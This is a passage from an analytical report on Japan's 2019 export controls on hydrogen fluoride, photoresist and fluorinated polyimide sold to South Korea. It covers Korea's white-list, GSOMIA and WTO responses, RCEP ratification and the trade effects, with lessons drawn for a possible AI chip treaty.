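The best early evidence for Korea's explanation came from Japan's own statements. In its notice of 1 July, METI first said that trust between the two countries had been "significantly damaged", and then gave the inappropriate cases as an additional reason. The Japan Times' *Japan defends tighter export controls amid South Korea wartime labor row* (2019) reports that Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshihide Suga denied the next day that Japan was retaliating. But he also said that trust had suffered because Korea had not offered a satisfactory solution on the wartime workers before the G20 summit. That deadline has no obvious connection to the re-export of hydrogen fluoride.

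Abe added to the confusion on 6 August, four days after his cabinet agreed to remove Korea from the white list, by saying that the bigger problem was trust in keeping promises between countries. The Korea Times took this as a reference to the court rulings, which was the natural reading. A month later, in a column mostly about forced labour, Kono insisted that forced labour and export controls were "completely separate issues".

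Japan acted in the week after the G20 summit, when the rulings were eight months old and Korea had refused arbitration. The lapse in consultations does not explain this timing, because talks had stopped three years earlier and Japan had left Korea's simplified procedures in place throughout.

Japan also did not act as if it mainly wanted to resume the talks. Korea asked for consultations on 3 July. Nakajima Tomoyoshi's chronology of the dispute, *日本の対韓国輸出管理強化*, records that Japan refused and held only a working-level briefing on 12 July. *Tokyo reaffirms its stance on tech export curbs* (Kim, 2019) relays a Korean official's account of the meeting, which lasted nearly six hours. The Japanese side said it was not necessarily accusing Korea of passing the materials to third countries such as North Korea. The Koreans complained that they had received no full explanation or warning before the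 rule took effect. Moon's office proposed an investigation by a United Nations panel or another international body, and wanted Japan to apologise if it cleared Korea. METI responded to the complaint about talks by saying that it had explained its concerns in July and would resume the dialogue once certain conditions were met.

The choice of materials looked suspicious too. By CISTEC's figures, Japanese firms had 70 to 90 percent of the market for them, and Korea's most important export industry could not easily do without them. CISTEC's paper describes incidents involving hydrogen fluoride but none involving the other two materials, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. METI's other reasons for choosing the three were that Japan was a major supplier and that Korean buyers often placed repeat orders at short notice. These are reasons for careful checks, but they also apply to the goods that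 Korean factories would miss soonest.

Kim Seung-ho, the deputy trade minister who put Korea's case at the WTO, told reporters that Japan had planned the measure "to gain the upper hand" in the forced-labour dispute. His government went further and accused Japan of trying to hold back Korea's future growth. CISTEC considers this a misunderstanding because the photoresist then in mass production needed no licence. But the type used for the most advanced chips did need one, so the rule's narrow scope is consistent with either explanation. The rule did little immediate harm but made Korean companies worry about their next generation of products.

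### What the evidence supports

Korea's accusation that Japan meant to cripple its chip industry now looks weak. METI granted licences within weeks, left most other goods alone and relaxed the photoresist rule before the end of the year. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (牧岡 and 張, 2023) found a large fall in Japanese exports to Korea only for hydrogen fluoride, the material about which Japan had a specific concern. But Japan could have been retaliating without wanting to do much damage, since showing that it could interrupt the supply would have been enough to put pressure on Seoul.

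The best evidence on motive appeared in February 2023, after Abe's death, when a Japanese publisher released a memoir based on interviews he gave from October 2020. Asia Business Daily's *Publication of Former Japanese Prime Minister Abe's Memoir* quotes him as saying that the export measures were a response to the Moon government, which had offered no solution after the rulings. He said Japan had linked the two issues to make Korea take forced labour more seriously. Abe also believed that Moon knew the ruling broke international law and was using anti-Japanese feeling to help his own government.

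These quotations come from a machine translation of a Korean newspaper's report on a Japanese book, so their exact wording deserves little weight. In the same newspaper's second account, *Abe Claims "Moon Jae-in Knew Forced Labor Ruling Violated International Law"*, Abe maintained that the issues were separate but admitted that they were intertwined. In both accounts, the prime minister who approved the measures connected them to the rulings, and he had no obvious reason to invent a link that his ministers had spent a year denying.

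The duration of the controls also counts against a purely technical explanation. In a June 2020 press conference published by METI (2020), the minister acknowledged that the export-control dialogue had resumed and that there had been improvements. METI nevertheless kept individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide until 2023. Before restoring the old arrangement, it confirmed that Korea would announce the withdrawal of its WTO complaint. A WTO complaint has no bearing on whether a chemical might reach a weapons plant, so this is further evidence against a purely technical explanation, though it is weaker than the memoir because governments often settle connected disputes together.

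The most likely explanation is that METI officials were genuinely worried, mainly about hydrogen fluoride, and that ministers chose to act on this concern in July 2019 because of the forced-labour dispute. This would explain why the officials could describe a real licensing problem while Suga and Abe kept bringing up broken promises. It is an inference, because the Japanese government has not released records of the internal discussions that would settle the matter.

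METI has also never disclosed which companies were involved in the "inappropriate" cases, what they shipped or what they did wrong. It said that the details concerned individual firms' business and that publishing them could hamper enforcement. Politicians in the ruling party said more. Itsunori Onodera, who chaired the party's security research commission, gave the example of a Korean order for 100 units of hydrogen fluoride, of which 70 seemed to go into production and nobody would account for the other 30. He gave no company or date, so nobody could check the story. Outsiders also did not know how many applications METI had received. Even CISTEC could not tell in November, so it is impossible to work out how often the ministry refused or delayed one.

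The Japan Foreign Trade Council, which represents Japanese trading companies, supported Korea's removal from the white list. But even the council, in its comments of 24 July, asked METI to identify, as far as possible, the goods, industries and companies that caused concern, so that its members could screen their sales properly. METI may have warned some firms privately, but the council probably would not have asked if its members already knew what to look for.

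Export control cases are normally confidential, but a ministry can share one with a partner government without publishing it. MOTIE asked Japan to do this on 12 July, and a few days later one of its directors again called for "clear evidence and facts", according to antidumping.vn's *South Korea Urges Japan to Accept Request for Talks Over Export Controls*. Without the details, Korea could neither correct the alleged failures nor show that they had not happened. The National Assembly would face the same difficulty with an AI treaty that let each state restrict chip supplies on undisclosed security grounds, even if the Diet approved the treaty.

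## Korea's response: the trade list, the intelligence pact and the WTO case, 2019 to 2022

Japan did not disclose the details of its accusations, so Korea could not disprove them and tried to put pressure on Japan in other ways. Between August and November 2019, it downgraded Japan on its own export list, gave notice that it would end the military intelligence agreement (GSOMIA) and filed a complaint at the WTO, while Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods. By late November, without a vote in the National Assembly, the Korean government had made both the agreement and the complaint depend on talks about export licences.

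### Korea's own white list

Korea had divided the destinations for its sensitive exports into category A, a white list of 29 countries that belonged to all four main export control regimes, and category B, which covered all other countries. *Korea removes Japan from whitelist in tit-for-tat move* (Nam, 2019) reports that the white list's easier treatment covered 1,735 items. On 12 August, MOTIE announced that it would split category A in two and put Japan alone in the lower tier, A-2. Firms selling to Japan would face category B rules "in principle", with individual permits replacing some blanket ones. According to CISTEC's account of the draft, an application for an individual permit would need five documents instead of three, and the review could take 15 days instead of five.

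MOTIE's minister, Sung Yun-mo, explained the change by saying that Korea could not cooperate closely with a country that ignored international principles or kept having "inappropriate cases" in its export controls. His wording was very close to Japan's. In July, METI had accused Korea of inappropriate cases without describing any. In early September, METI sent Korea a list of questions about the change. WorldECR's *Japan questions South Korea on ‘rationale’ for countermeasures* reports that METI warned it would consider the change "arbitrary and illegitimate" if Korea went ahead without answering them.

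The change took effect on 18 September. *Korea strips Japan of preferred trade partner status* (Nam, 2019) reports that, according to MOTIE, 91 percent of the public comments it received supported the change. MOTIE also denied that it was responding to Japan's removal of Korea from the Japanese list. The denial is hard to believe, because Japan was the only country in the new category and MOTIE announced it ten days after the Japanese cabinet's decision.

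The practical effect was small. A Korean official quoted by CISTEC (2019) said that fewer than 100 companies exported strategic goods to Japan and that these goods were a small part of Korea's sales there. The ministry promised to assign each applicant a dedicated reviewer and to approve normal trade as fast as possible. Korea could copy Japan's procedure, but Japanese factories did not depend on Korean goods the way Korean chipmakers depended on Japanese photoresist, so Korea needed leverage outside trade.

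### Notice to end the intelligence agreement

GSOMIA offered more leverage because the United States wanted to keep it. Korea had until 24 August to give notice that it would end the pact, or it would renew for another year. On 22 August, the presidential office announced that Korea would end it. Kim You-geun, a deputy director of the National Security Council, said Japan's removal of Korea from its white list had caused a "grave change" in security cooperation, DW reports. Korea sent the formal notice the next day.

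Korea's argument was stronger than Japan acknowledged. Japan had said, on security grounds, that it could not rely on Korea's handling of sensitive chemicals, so Korea could reasonably ask why Japan still trusted it with military secrets. Seoul maintained that Japan had been the first to connect security with export controls. METI rejected any connection, replying that its licensing review was a domestic measure, on "an entirely different level" from an agreement between governments.

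Japan's foreign minister, Taro Kono, took the same position on the night of the announcement. In *Regarding the Decision by the Government of the Republic of Korea* (2019), he called the two issues "of totally different nature" and accused Seoul of misjudging the region's security situation. He also summoned the Korean ambassador. But he did not keep the issues apart for long. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's transcript, *Extraordinary Press Conference by Foreign Minister Taro Kono* (2019), a reporter asked about the quarrel spreading from history to economics and security, and Kono answered that the most important problem between the two countries was the Korean court ruling on forced labour.

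Kono had met his Korean counterpart, Kang Kyung-wha, the day before, and the two had agreed that their ministries would keep talking. The presidential office in Seoul still ended the intelligence pact. An understanding between two foreign ministries about when to ratify a treaty might be just as fragile.

### American pressure and the November bargain

Washington objected within days. In a speech published as CSIS's *The Importance of U.S.-Japan-Korea Trilateral Defense Cooperation*, Randall Schriver, a senior Pentagon official, expressed "strong concern and disappointment" and asked both allies to keep historical disputes out of military cooperation. Seoul insisted it had told the Americans in advance, but WNIJ (2019) reports that Schriver contradicted this.

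The pressure grew as the November deadline approached. US Defense Secretary Mark Esper went to Seoul on 15 November and said that only North Korea and China would benefit if the agreement lapsed. At the same event, Korea's defence minister, Jeong Kyeong-doo, said the agreement was important for cooperation among the three countries, even though his government was about to end it (Garamone, 2019, *U.S., South Korean Defense Leaders Talk Military Exercises*). On 21 November, the US Senate took up a resolution urging Japan and Korea to rebuild trust (Congressional Record, 2019, *Reaffirming the Importance of the General Security of Military Information Agreement*) and passed it the same day by unanimous consent (LegiScan, 2019, *US SR435*).

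On 22 November, about six hours before the agreement was due to expire, Kim You-geun announced that Korea had suspended its notice of termination, on condition that it could end the agreement at any time. According to The Korea Times, he added that Korea would not proceed with its WTO complaint while the two governments were seriously negotiating on export controls. *South Korea reverses decision to suspend intelligence deal with Japan* (Lee and Takenaka, 2019) quotes him as saying that Japan had "expressed its understanding", which is well short of agreeing to the condition.

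Japan gave less in return than Korea wanted. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), Seoul had made clear that the agreement would continue only if Japan removed its controls and put Korea back on the white list. METI offered talks but said it would not restore Korea to the list immediately. The Carnegie Endowment also describes the suspension as a three-month extension, but a Korean official told Lee and Takenaka that Korea had set no deadline and intended to end the agreement if the talks failed. Later events fit the official's account.

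The two governments also disagreed about who had moved first. President Moon's office said it had suspended the notice after Tokyo agreed to reopen talks. METI said it had decided to resume them after Seoul told it of the plan to halt the WTO case, as paNOW reports. Each could tell its public that the other had made the first concession. Officials can arrange this privately in the last hours before a deadline, but two parliaments would find it much harder because they debate and vote in public, on dates that everyone can compare.

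### A condition with no end date

GSOMIA's continuation remained conditional long after November. The South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) still describes the termination as suspended, says that Korea could end the agreement's effect at any time, and demands a change of attitude from Japan. It calls the security reasons for the 2019 controls a pretext.

Korea may not have been able to carry out its threat. It claimed the right to revive its August 2019 notice whenever it chose, perhaps years later. Japan might have argued that the notice had lapsed and that Korea needed to give a new one. Korea never tried to revive it, so the question was not settled.

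Korea's threat to end the intelligence agreement had limited success. It helped bring METI back to formal talks that had stopped in 2016, and four weeks later METI partly relaxed the photoresist rule. But the individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide stayed in place, and Korea stayed in GSOMIA anyway. Japanese officials must have noticed that the threat was easy to maintain but hard to carry out, because leaving would have angered Washington and deprived Korea of intelligence on North Korean missiles.

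This method also differs from conditional approval of a treaty, because Korea was already a party to GSOMIA and made its continued participation depend on Japan's conduct. Following this example, the National Assembly would approve an AI treaty first and threaten to leave if Japan misused its licensing powers. That approach suits a country that mainly fears how its partner will behave after approval.

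### The WTO case, from complaint to panel

Korea first took its complaint to a general meeting of WTO members in July 2019. Japan's ambassador, Junichi Ihara, told them that a national security measure was "not an appropriate agenda for the WTO", according to Business Recorder. Third World Network reports that Japan also argued that free trade did not rule out checks on goods that could be diverted to military use.

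On 11 September 2019, Korea formally asked Japan for consultations, the compulsory first stage of a WTO dispute. The case, DS590, covered the licensing of the three materials and related technology, but not Korea's removal from the white list. Officials met in October and November without settling anything, and Korea then paused the case as part of the bargain of 22 November.

METI and MOTIE held policy dialogues during the pause, in December 2019 and March 2020. Meanwhile, Korea tried to remove Japan's stated reasons for the controls one by one. Moon's *Korea, Japan Resume WTO Litigation Procedure* lists three complaints that MOTIE said it had dealt with: the lapse in talks, weak catch-all controls on goods with conventional military uses, and a shortage of export control staff. MOTIE official Na Seung-sik added that no security problem had arisen with the three materials in the 11 months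 since the rule began. Korea wanted Japan's answer by the end of May.

Na said Japan's reply was "not the answer we expected". On 2 June 2020, Korea announced that it was resuming the WTO case because Japan was not conducting the normal dialogue on which the pause depended. At the end of the month, METI's minister, Hiroshi Kajiyama, said Japan still needed to check how effective Korea's system was in practice. In principle this was fair, since a new law or a larger office does not show that anyone enforces the rules. But Korea had already met the conditions it knew about, and Japan did not publicly say what result would satisfy this further one.

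Either parliament could cause the same trouble by making its approval of an AI treaty depend on "adequate" controls in the other country. That country could change its laws and still not know whether it had done enough.

Korea asked for a panel of judges on 18 June. Under WTO rules, the accused country can block the first request, but the second succeeds unless every member, including the complainant, agrees to reject it. Japan blocked the request on 29 June. The United States told the meeting that national security measures were not suitable for a WTO ruling, and suggested that the two countries ask the WTO's director-general or another trusted member to mediate if they could not settle the dispute themselves (antidumping.vn, *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*, 2020, a reprint of the WTO's report of the meeting). Kim's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale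 Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO* reports that Korea asked again on 29 July and got its panel.

By then the two sides disagreed about which step should come first. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry Kajiyama* (2020), the minister asked Korea to suspend the case so that the dialogue could restart. Korea had already suspended it once and thought it had received too little in return. After the WTO set up the panel, a METI official said policy dialogue with Korea had become difficult, according to Deccan Herald.

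### The legal claims against Japan

Korea alleged in its request for consultations that Japan had broken "various provisions" of the WTO agreements, according to Inside Trade's *South Korea escalates trade fight with Japan via WTO challenge*. Its main factual claim was that Japan's licensing change rested on "political considerations unrelated to any legitimate export control considerations", as quoted in the American Society of International Law commentary *New WTO Ruling on National Security in Qatar-Saudi Arabia Case*. Korea told WTO members that the rule had caused needless delay, uncertainty and cost. It later called the measures a "disguised restriction on trade", according to the South China Morning Post.

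The best guide to the law is Kawase (2021), in *Potential Conflict between the WTO System and the Security Trade Control System*. Kawase, a Japanese professor of trade law, identifies three rules in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, that any system of export controls tends to break:

- **Article I:1** requires a member to give every other member the best treatment it gives to anyone, including in its export procedures. Japan let exporters use bulk licences for the three materials when they sold to other trusted countries, but withdrew them for Korea.
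- **Article XI:1** forbids restrictions on the quantity of exports, other than duties and similar charges. A licence that a ministry may refuse can be such a restriction.
- **Article XIII:1** requires a member that does restrict a product to restrict it equally for all destinations. Japan singled out one.

Kawase thinks the export control regimes themselves clearly break these rules, because their members treat the same product differently depending on its destination. Korea therefore had a good chance of showing a breach, as would anyone challenging almost any country's export controls. The outcome would depend on whether Japan could use the national security exception.

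### Japan's security defence

Japan relied on Article XXI of GATT, which lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials, concern the arms trade or other goods supplied "directly or indirectly" to a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The words "which it considers" leave a lot to the member's judgement, and governments had long disputed whether anyone else could review that judgement.

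WTO panels had first ruled on the national security defence shortly before DS590 reached the panel stage. In April 2019, a panel ruled on limits that Russia had placed on goods crossing its territory during its conflict with Ukraine. The panel accepted Russia's defence after examining it, but held that a member could not use national security as an "incantation" to escape review. Panels would decide whether an emergency existed, while the member could decide what was necessary, provided that it acted in good faith. To show good faith, the member had to state the security interest at stake and give a minimally plausible account of how its measure protected that interest.

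A second panel applied the same test in June 2020, about two weeks before Japan blocked Korea's first request. Qatar had complained that Saudi Arabia was failing to protect the intellectual property of beIN, a Qatari company. The panel found that the breach between the two countries amounted to an emergency. It accepted Saudi measures that kept beIN from getting lawyers for civil cases, because they had some connection with cutting off contact with Qatar. But even under this weak test of plausibility, it did not accept Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a company there that was infringing beIN's rights.

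Neither ruling settles how the case against Japan would have ended. Both concerned emergencies, and Kawase does not think Japan could have claimed one. Japan would instead have had to argue that the three materials might supply a military establishment. No panel had ruled on that part of Article XXI. Its wording is broad enough to cover chemicals used to make something else, but Japan would have needed to show that the trade was "for the purpose of" supplying a military, which is difficult when the known customers make memory chips and phone screens.

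Japan would then have faced the test of good faith. Kawase reads decisions by other international courts as suggesting that a state breaks this duty if it uses a security exception for some other purpose. Statements by Abe, his chief cabinet secretary and his trade minister connecting the controls with forced labour would have hurt Japan's case. WTO rules also forbid members to use unilateral trade measures to change another member's policy. In Japan's favour, panels also judge a measure by its design and operation. The three materials were on international control lists, METI did grant licences, and there was a real concern about hydrogen fluoride. Kawase thought it would be crucial for Japan to explain why it had picked these three materials and why it had refused Korea's request for talks after the rule began.

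Japan's past arguments would have made it awkward to withhold its security reasons. As a third party in the Russian case, it had proposed that a government invoking Article XXI should identify its specific security interest and explain why the measure was necessary, with due care for sensitive information. According to ASIL's commentary, Japan would probably have had to meet roughly that standard. METI could perhaps have shown the panel, in confidence, the details it never made public. If it was unwilling or unable to do so, Japan would have had difficulty defending the measure under Articles I:1 and XIII:1.

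### Why no ruling came

Korea suspended the case in March 2023, and the panel never ruled. The two governments first had to agree on three panellists. If they failed to do so within 20 days, either could ask the WTO's director-general to choose them, so Japan could delay the case but not block it. Once the panellists were chosen, a ruling would normally have taken about a year.

A Korean victory would have had little legal effect. The losing side in a WTO case can appeal, but the Appellate Body had been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. METI's *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body* records that the last member's term ended a year later. A country that appealed could therefore put off the final decision indefinitely. AP (2020) pointed out that Japan had this option on the day the WTO set up the panel. A group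 of members had created a substitute appeals procedure that April, but Japan declined to join it and explained why at the meeting where it blocked Korea's request. WTO Center quotes a Geneva diplomat who predicted that the case would not conclude "for several years".

Korea probably understood this when it revived the case. Na said that a complaint could prove objectively that the rule was unlawful and discourage other governments from imposing similar rules. Publicity would bring those benefits even without an enforceable ruling. Korea could also drop the case later in exchange for a concession.

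Kawase argued that neither country should want a ruling. He called DS590 a "wrong case", a 1980s trade lawyer's term for a dispute that a court cannot settle sensibly under its existing rules. If the panel ruled against Japan, governments would accuse the WTO of interfering with their security. If it deferred to Japan, China could cite the ruling to defend its own export restrictions, which would later hurt Japan. He is persuasive about the risk to the WTO but less so about Korea, which had tried bilateral talks and found that Japan could end or prolong them as it liked. His argument would leave the buyer of a restricted material with no remedy except to withhold something in return, which is how GSOMIA came into the dispute.

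Negotiators of an AI treaty therefore could not assume that the WTO would protect either country if the other misused its licensing powers. If the treaty had no working court or inspection body of its own, a suspicious member of the National Assembly could cite DS590, a complaint that produced no judgment in three and a half years.

### A treaty both parliaments approved during the dispute

Japan and Korea signed a major trade treaty during the dispute. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) joins fifteen Asian and Pacific countries, including China and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and was the first agreement to lower tariffs between Japan and Korea. ASIL's commentary had raised the possibility in 2020 that the chip dispute might affect RCEP's conclusion. All fifteen countries signed on 15 November 2020, less than four months after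 the WTO set up the panel.

Japan's Diet approved RCEP in April 2021, and Japan deposited its instrument of ratification in June. Korea's National Assembly approved the agreement in December. Japan still required individual licences for two of the three materials, Korea had suspended but not withdrawn its notice to terminate GSOMIA, and the WTO case, DS590, was still open.

The Diet approved the treaty more than seven months before the Assembly did, so it clearly did not wait for Korea's vote. The dates leave open whether some Korean members wanted Japan to commit itself first, and what individual members of either parliament asked for in committee. But both parliaments approved a treaty that included the other country, despite the worst quarrel between the two since 1965.

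RCEP is a questionable test of joint ratification because it did not need both Japan and Korea. The treaty could take effect once six ASEAN members and three of the other five signatories had ratified it, and China, Australia and New Zealand could have been those three. Enough countries had ratified by early November 2021 for it to take effect on 1 January 2022. The Assembly was therefore voting on whether Korea would join an arrangement that was going ahead between Japan and China anyway. Delaying ratification to punish Japan would mostly have hurt Korean exporters, who would have paid higher tariffs in the Chinese market than their Japanese competitors.

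RCEP also protected whichever country ratified first from giving the other concessions without getting any in return. Japan did not have to lower its tariffs on Korean goods until Korea joined on 1 February 2022. METI's *Korea* notes that Korea now applies RCEP rates to Japanese goods. Under a treaty limiting AI chips, by contrast, a country that ratified early might have to restrict its own factories or admit inspectors while its neighbour carried on as before.

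RCEP also did not require either country to trust the other's export licensing. Kawase notes that its Article 17.13 contains a security exception similar to GATT's. Japan could therefore join without giving up the power it had used in 2019, even if Korea did not believe Japan would use it fairly. A treaty on AI chips would probably have to limit that power, and if both countries had to ratify it before it took effect, either parliament could delay it for both.

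## What the controls did to trade and to Korea's reliance on Japan

When Japan announced its licence change in July 2019, Samsung reportedly had about a month's supply of hydrogen fluoride, and some reports suggested it might cut production by 20 to 30 percent to make the supply last. Korean production was not seriously harmed, but the licence change altered what factories bought and from where, and the effects differed greatly among the three materials.

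### How much Korea bought from Japan

The first press figures made Korea look heavily reliant on Japan. Shang, in *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?*, reported that Japan supplied 94 percent of Korea's imported fluorinated polyimide, 92 percent of its photoresist and 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride in the first five months of 2019. The economists Makioka and Zhang (牧岡 and 張) give lower shares for 2018. Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, gives a third set of shares, covering January 2018 to June 2019.

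| Material | Shang | Makioka and Zhang | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 92% | 88% | 94% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 44% | 32% | 43% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% | 21% | 45% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the use of different product codes. Customs authorities share a set of six-digit codes, and each country can add digits to divide a category further. Makioka and Zhang used the six-digit codes, which cover much more than the chemicals Japan restricted. Kim used Korea's ten-digit codes, which give figures for photoresist and hydrogen fluoride close to those in the press, so the press figures probably came from similar codes.

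Korea's reliance on Japan for fluorinated polyimide is harder to measure. Makioka and Zhang looked for the material under one code and Kim under a very different one, while Shang gives no code for the 94 percent. Hwang reports in *Japan's Export Controls Hold Steady* that the Korea International Trade Association also found a share above 90 percent. Shang writes that production depended on a single Japanese company. If that is right, the two lower figures include other plastics, and the press figure is the better estimate.

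Even an accurate share is a poor measure of dependence, because it does not show whether a factory could do without the product. In 2018 Korea paid an average of about $150 a kilogram for Japanese photoresist, while resist for EUV printing costs roughly $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram. The types that needed a licence made up less than 1 percent of the photoresist category by weight, so Korea could have lost all of them with hardly any change in the tonnage.

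### Why hydrogen fluoride fell and stayed down

Demand for memory chips slumped in 2019, so a plain comparison of trade before and after July would prove little. Makioka and Zhang instead compared Japan's monthly exports of each restricted material to Korea with its exports of related chemicals and its exports to other countries, from January 2018 to May 2021. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In simplified form, the equation is:

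ln(exports) = β × (restricted material going to Korea) + country, product and month effects

The effects at the end remove anything that hit all Japanese exports to one country, or all exports of one product, in a given month. β measures the remaining change in the restricted trade. Makioka and Zhang estimated β separately for each quarter. This approach, called an event study, shows whether the restricted trade was already diverging from other trade before the rule began.

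The method assumes that, without the controls, the restricted trade would have moved in parallel with the rest, which nobody can prove. The study therefore also uses synthetic control, which compares Korea's imports from Japan with a weighted mix of other trade flows that had tracked them closely until July 2019. For hydrogen fluoride, imports of the same chemical from China and of a group of related compounds from Japan together made up three-quarters of the mix. The study also repeats the main estimate 1,000 times on trade that Japan had not restricted, to see how often an equally large fall occurred by chance.

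Japan lost most of its hydrogen fluoride trade with Korea almost at once. The study's β of −3.44 for the third quarter of 2019 means that exports to Korea were 96.8 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. An earlier version, which Makioka and Zhang summarised in a 2023 column, put the fall at 87.9 percent. Simple import figures are closer to the earlier estimate. Lee's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* puts monthly imports from Japan at $5.29 million in June 2019 and $680,000 the following May, a drop of 87 percent.

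Much of the early collapse in trade must have come from waiting for licences. METI reviewed hydrogen fluoride exports so slowly that very little that needed a licence could have left Japan in the third quarter. A delay of two or three months would certainly affect a factory with one month's stock, so Kim's claim that Japan never enforced any restriction in practice is true only if a restriction means a refusal.

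The trade was still low in 2021 most likely because Korean chipmakers had started buying hydrogen fluoride at home. Waiting does not explain it. Makioka and Zhang found that imports from the United States and Taiwan jumped, while Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride changed little. But Kim, using the narrower Korean code, found that total imports fell by 53 percent and that even imports from China fell by 35 percent. Korean chipmakers still needed chemicals, since total imports of photoresist rose by 19 percent over the same period.

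Korean suppliers met the demand surprisingly quickly. In January 2020 MOTIE announced that the chemical company Soulbrain could mass-produce very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride. Mizuho Bank cites reports that the liquid reached "twelve nines", or 99.9999999999 percent, about the purity that the Japanese supplier Stella Chemifa advertises. SK Materials began making hydrogen fluoride gas that June, at a lower purity. By September Samsung was using Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its manufacturing.

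Mizuho Bank also explains why this had not happened earlier. Korean chipmakers had known the risk at least since the 2011 earthquake in Japan disrupted their supplies, but importing was the most efficient option. Japanese suppliers were reluctant to produce in Korea because they feared losing their technology. Testing a replacement also meant stopping a working production line, which factory managers did not want to do while the existing chemical arrived on time. Japan's rule gave chipmakers a reason to stop the line and test replacements. Once they had done so, they had little reason to switch back, and the bank predicted in March 2023 that Japanese exports were unlikely to recover even under easier licensing.

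### Photoresist from Belgium

Korean buyers responded to the same rule by stockpiling photoresist. By Kim's figures, photoresist imports from Japan rose 92 percent in July 2019, fell by two-thirds two months later and were back to normal after a year. Makioka and Zhang found no significant effect on Japan's photoresist exports to Korea, but their result is weakened because most of the trade they measured never needed an individual licence.

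The change was clearer in Korea's imports from Belgium. Makioka and Zhang estimate that photoresist imports rose by 947.5 percent in the third quarter of 2019. The price per kilogram rose much more than the quantity, which suggests that Korea had begun buying the expensive EUV type. Makioka and Zhang call this a successful substitution for Japanese supplies.

Kim disagrees and has the better argument. Samsung got around METI's licensing by buying six to ten months' worth of resist from the Belgian supplier, but it was still buying from a Japanese company, because the supplier was a joint venture of Japan's JSR and a Belgian research institute. Japan's photoresist exports to Belgium also rose at about the same time, so some of the resist may have come from Japan through Belgium.

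Trade in fluorinated polyimide changed least. Makioka and Zhang found no effect, while Kim found a small shift from Japan to China. Hwang reports the trade association's view that disruption was limited because Korean firms had made good progress on producing polyimide before the controls.

Some of Makioka and Zhang's other estimates are hard to accept as effects of the rule. They estimate that Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment fell by 98.6 percent from the Netherlands and 97.4 percent from Germany in the third quarter of 2019, and they suggest that factories stopped buying machines because they could not get the chemicals to run them. An earlier version of their paper put the falls at 54.7 and 72.6 percent. Chipmakers buy these machines a few at a time, so quarterly imports swing widely, and the memory slump was another reason to delay purchases. Korean exports of such equipment to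 China rose sharply in the same quarter. Samsung and SK hynix may have been moving production closer to other supplies, but trade totals cannot confirm this.

### Why buyers hoard or switch

Kim built a model to explain why the same rule led buyers to stockpile one material and abandon another. In the model, a firm makes its product from two versions of an input, one Japanese and one from elsewhere, and must order both two weeks before using them. Under the rule, Japan might refuse a future shipment, so the firm has reason to buy more now. The rule also adds paperwork that makes every Japanese shipment more expensive, so the firm has reason to buy elsewhere. Which effect is stronger depends on Japan's initial share, how easily the firm can substitute one version for the other, and how much the paperwork costs.

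Nobody knows how likely Korean buyers thought a refusal was, so Kim tied the probability to the number of news articles about the dispute and adjusted the link until the model fitted the trade data. The estimated probability peaks at 44.5 percent in early August 2019 and is below 4 percent by late 2020. The fitted model puts July 2019 imports from Japan at 2.02 times their normal level for photoresist (the actual figure was 1.92), 1.29 times for polyimide (1.09) and 0.20 times for hydrogen fluoride (0.17).

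Kim concludes that Japan's initial share reliably predicts how buyers respond, with buyers hoarding when they have almost no other supplier and switching when they have several. The share seems to explain the direction of the change, but not its size. When Kim assumes that all three materials are equally easy to replace and face the same extra costs, hydrogen fluoride falls only to 61 percent of its normal level, when it actually fell to 17 percent. Kim also assumes that Japan lets every shipment through without a long wait, so METI's slow handling of hydrogen fluoride licences could account for much of the difference.

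The rule also affected chemicals that it did not cover. Kim looked at 12 of these used in chipmaking and found that imports of several, including phosphoric acid and varnishes, jumped after July 2019, apparently because Korean firms stocked up for fear that Japan would extend the rule. But the firms kept buying from Japan. By the end of 2020, Japan's share had fallen for seven of the 12 and risen for five, and no share had moved by much more than six percentage points. The large and lasting switch away from Japan came in the one material where licensing had seriously interrupted supply.

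### Korea's subsidies and new factories

In August 2019 the Korean government named 100 strategic products, including the three materials, and promised 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years to get Korean firms to make them. In July 2020 it extended the list to 338 products and said it would spend more than 5 trillion won on new technology by 2022.

Localisation has since become part of Korea's chip law. In August 2026, the Korean newspaper Electronic Times discussed the Semiconductor Special Act, which had recently taken effect. The act's main tasks include stabilising supply chains and strengthening makers of materials, parts and equipment. The newspaper also relayed an industry complaint that officials now watch for breaks in supply, but that it is unclear who tracks whether Korean suppliers are growing.

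The subsidies seem to have helped firms expand more than invent. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, studied listed Korean companies and found that those able to make the restricted materials did not increase their research spending after Japan imposed the controls. They added physical assets such as plant, and their sales rose. Baek and colleagues also found no evidence that the subsidies raised research spending, although subsidised firms became more profitable.

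This fits Mizuho Bank's account, in which customers' reluctance to test a new supplier had held Korean firms back more than a lack of knowledge had. A firm that already knew how to purify hydrogen fluoride needed a bigger plant and a willing buyer. Makioka and Zhang's figures for four Korean chemical companies show the same pattern. Investment roughly tripled between 2019 and 2020, and average sales in 2019–2021 were 38.7 percent higher than in the three years before. Sales had already been rising, so Japan's rule did not cause all of the increase.

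The same explanation is less encouraging for photoresist. EUV resist requires knowledge that Korean firms do not yet have, and neither the controls nor the subsidies seem to have changed their research spending. The study covers short-term responses, and a research programme could take longer to appear in the data, but Korea still had no large domestic supplier of EUV resist in 2025.

### What Japan lost

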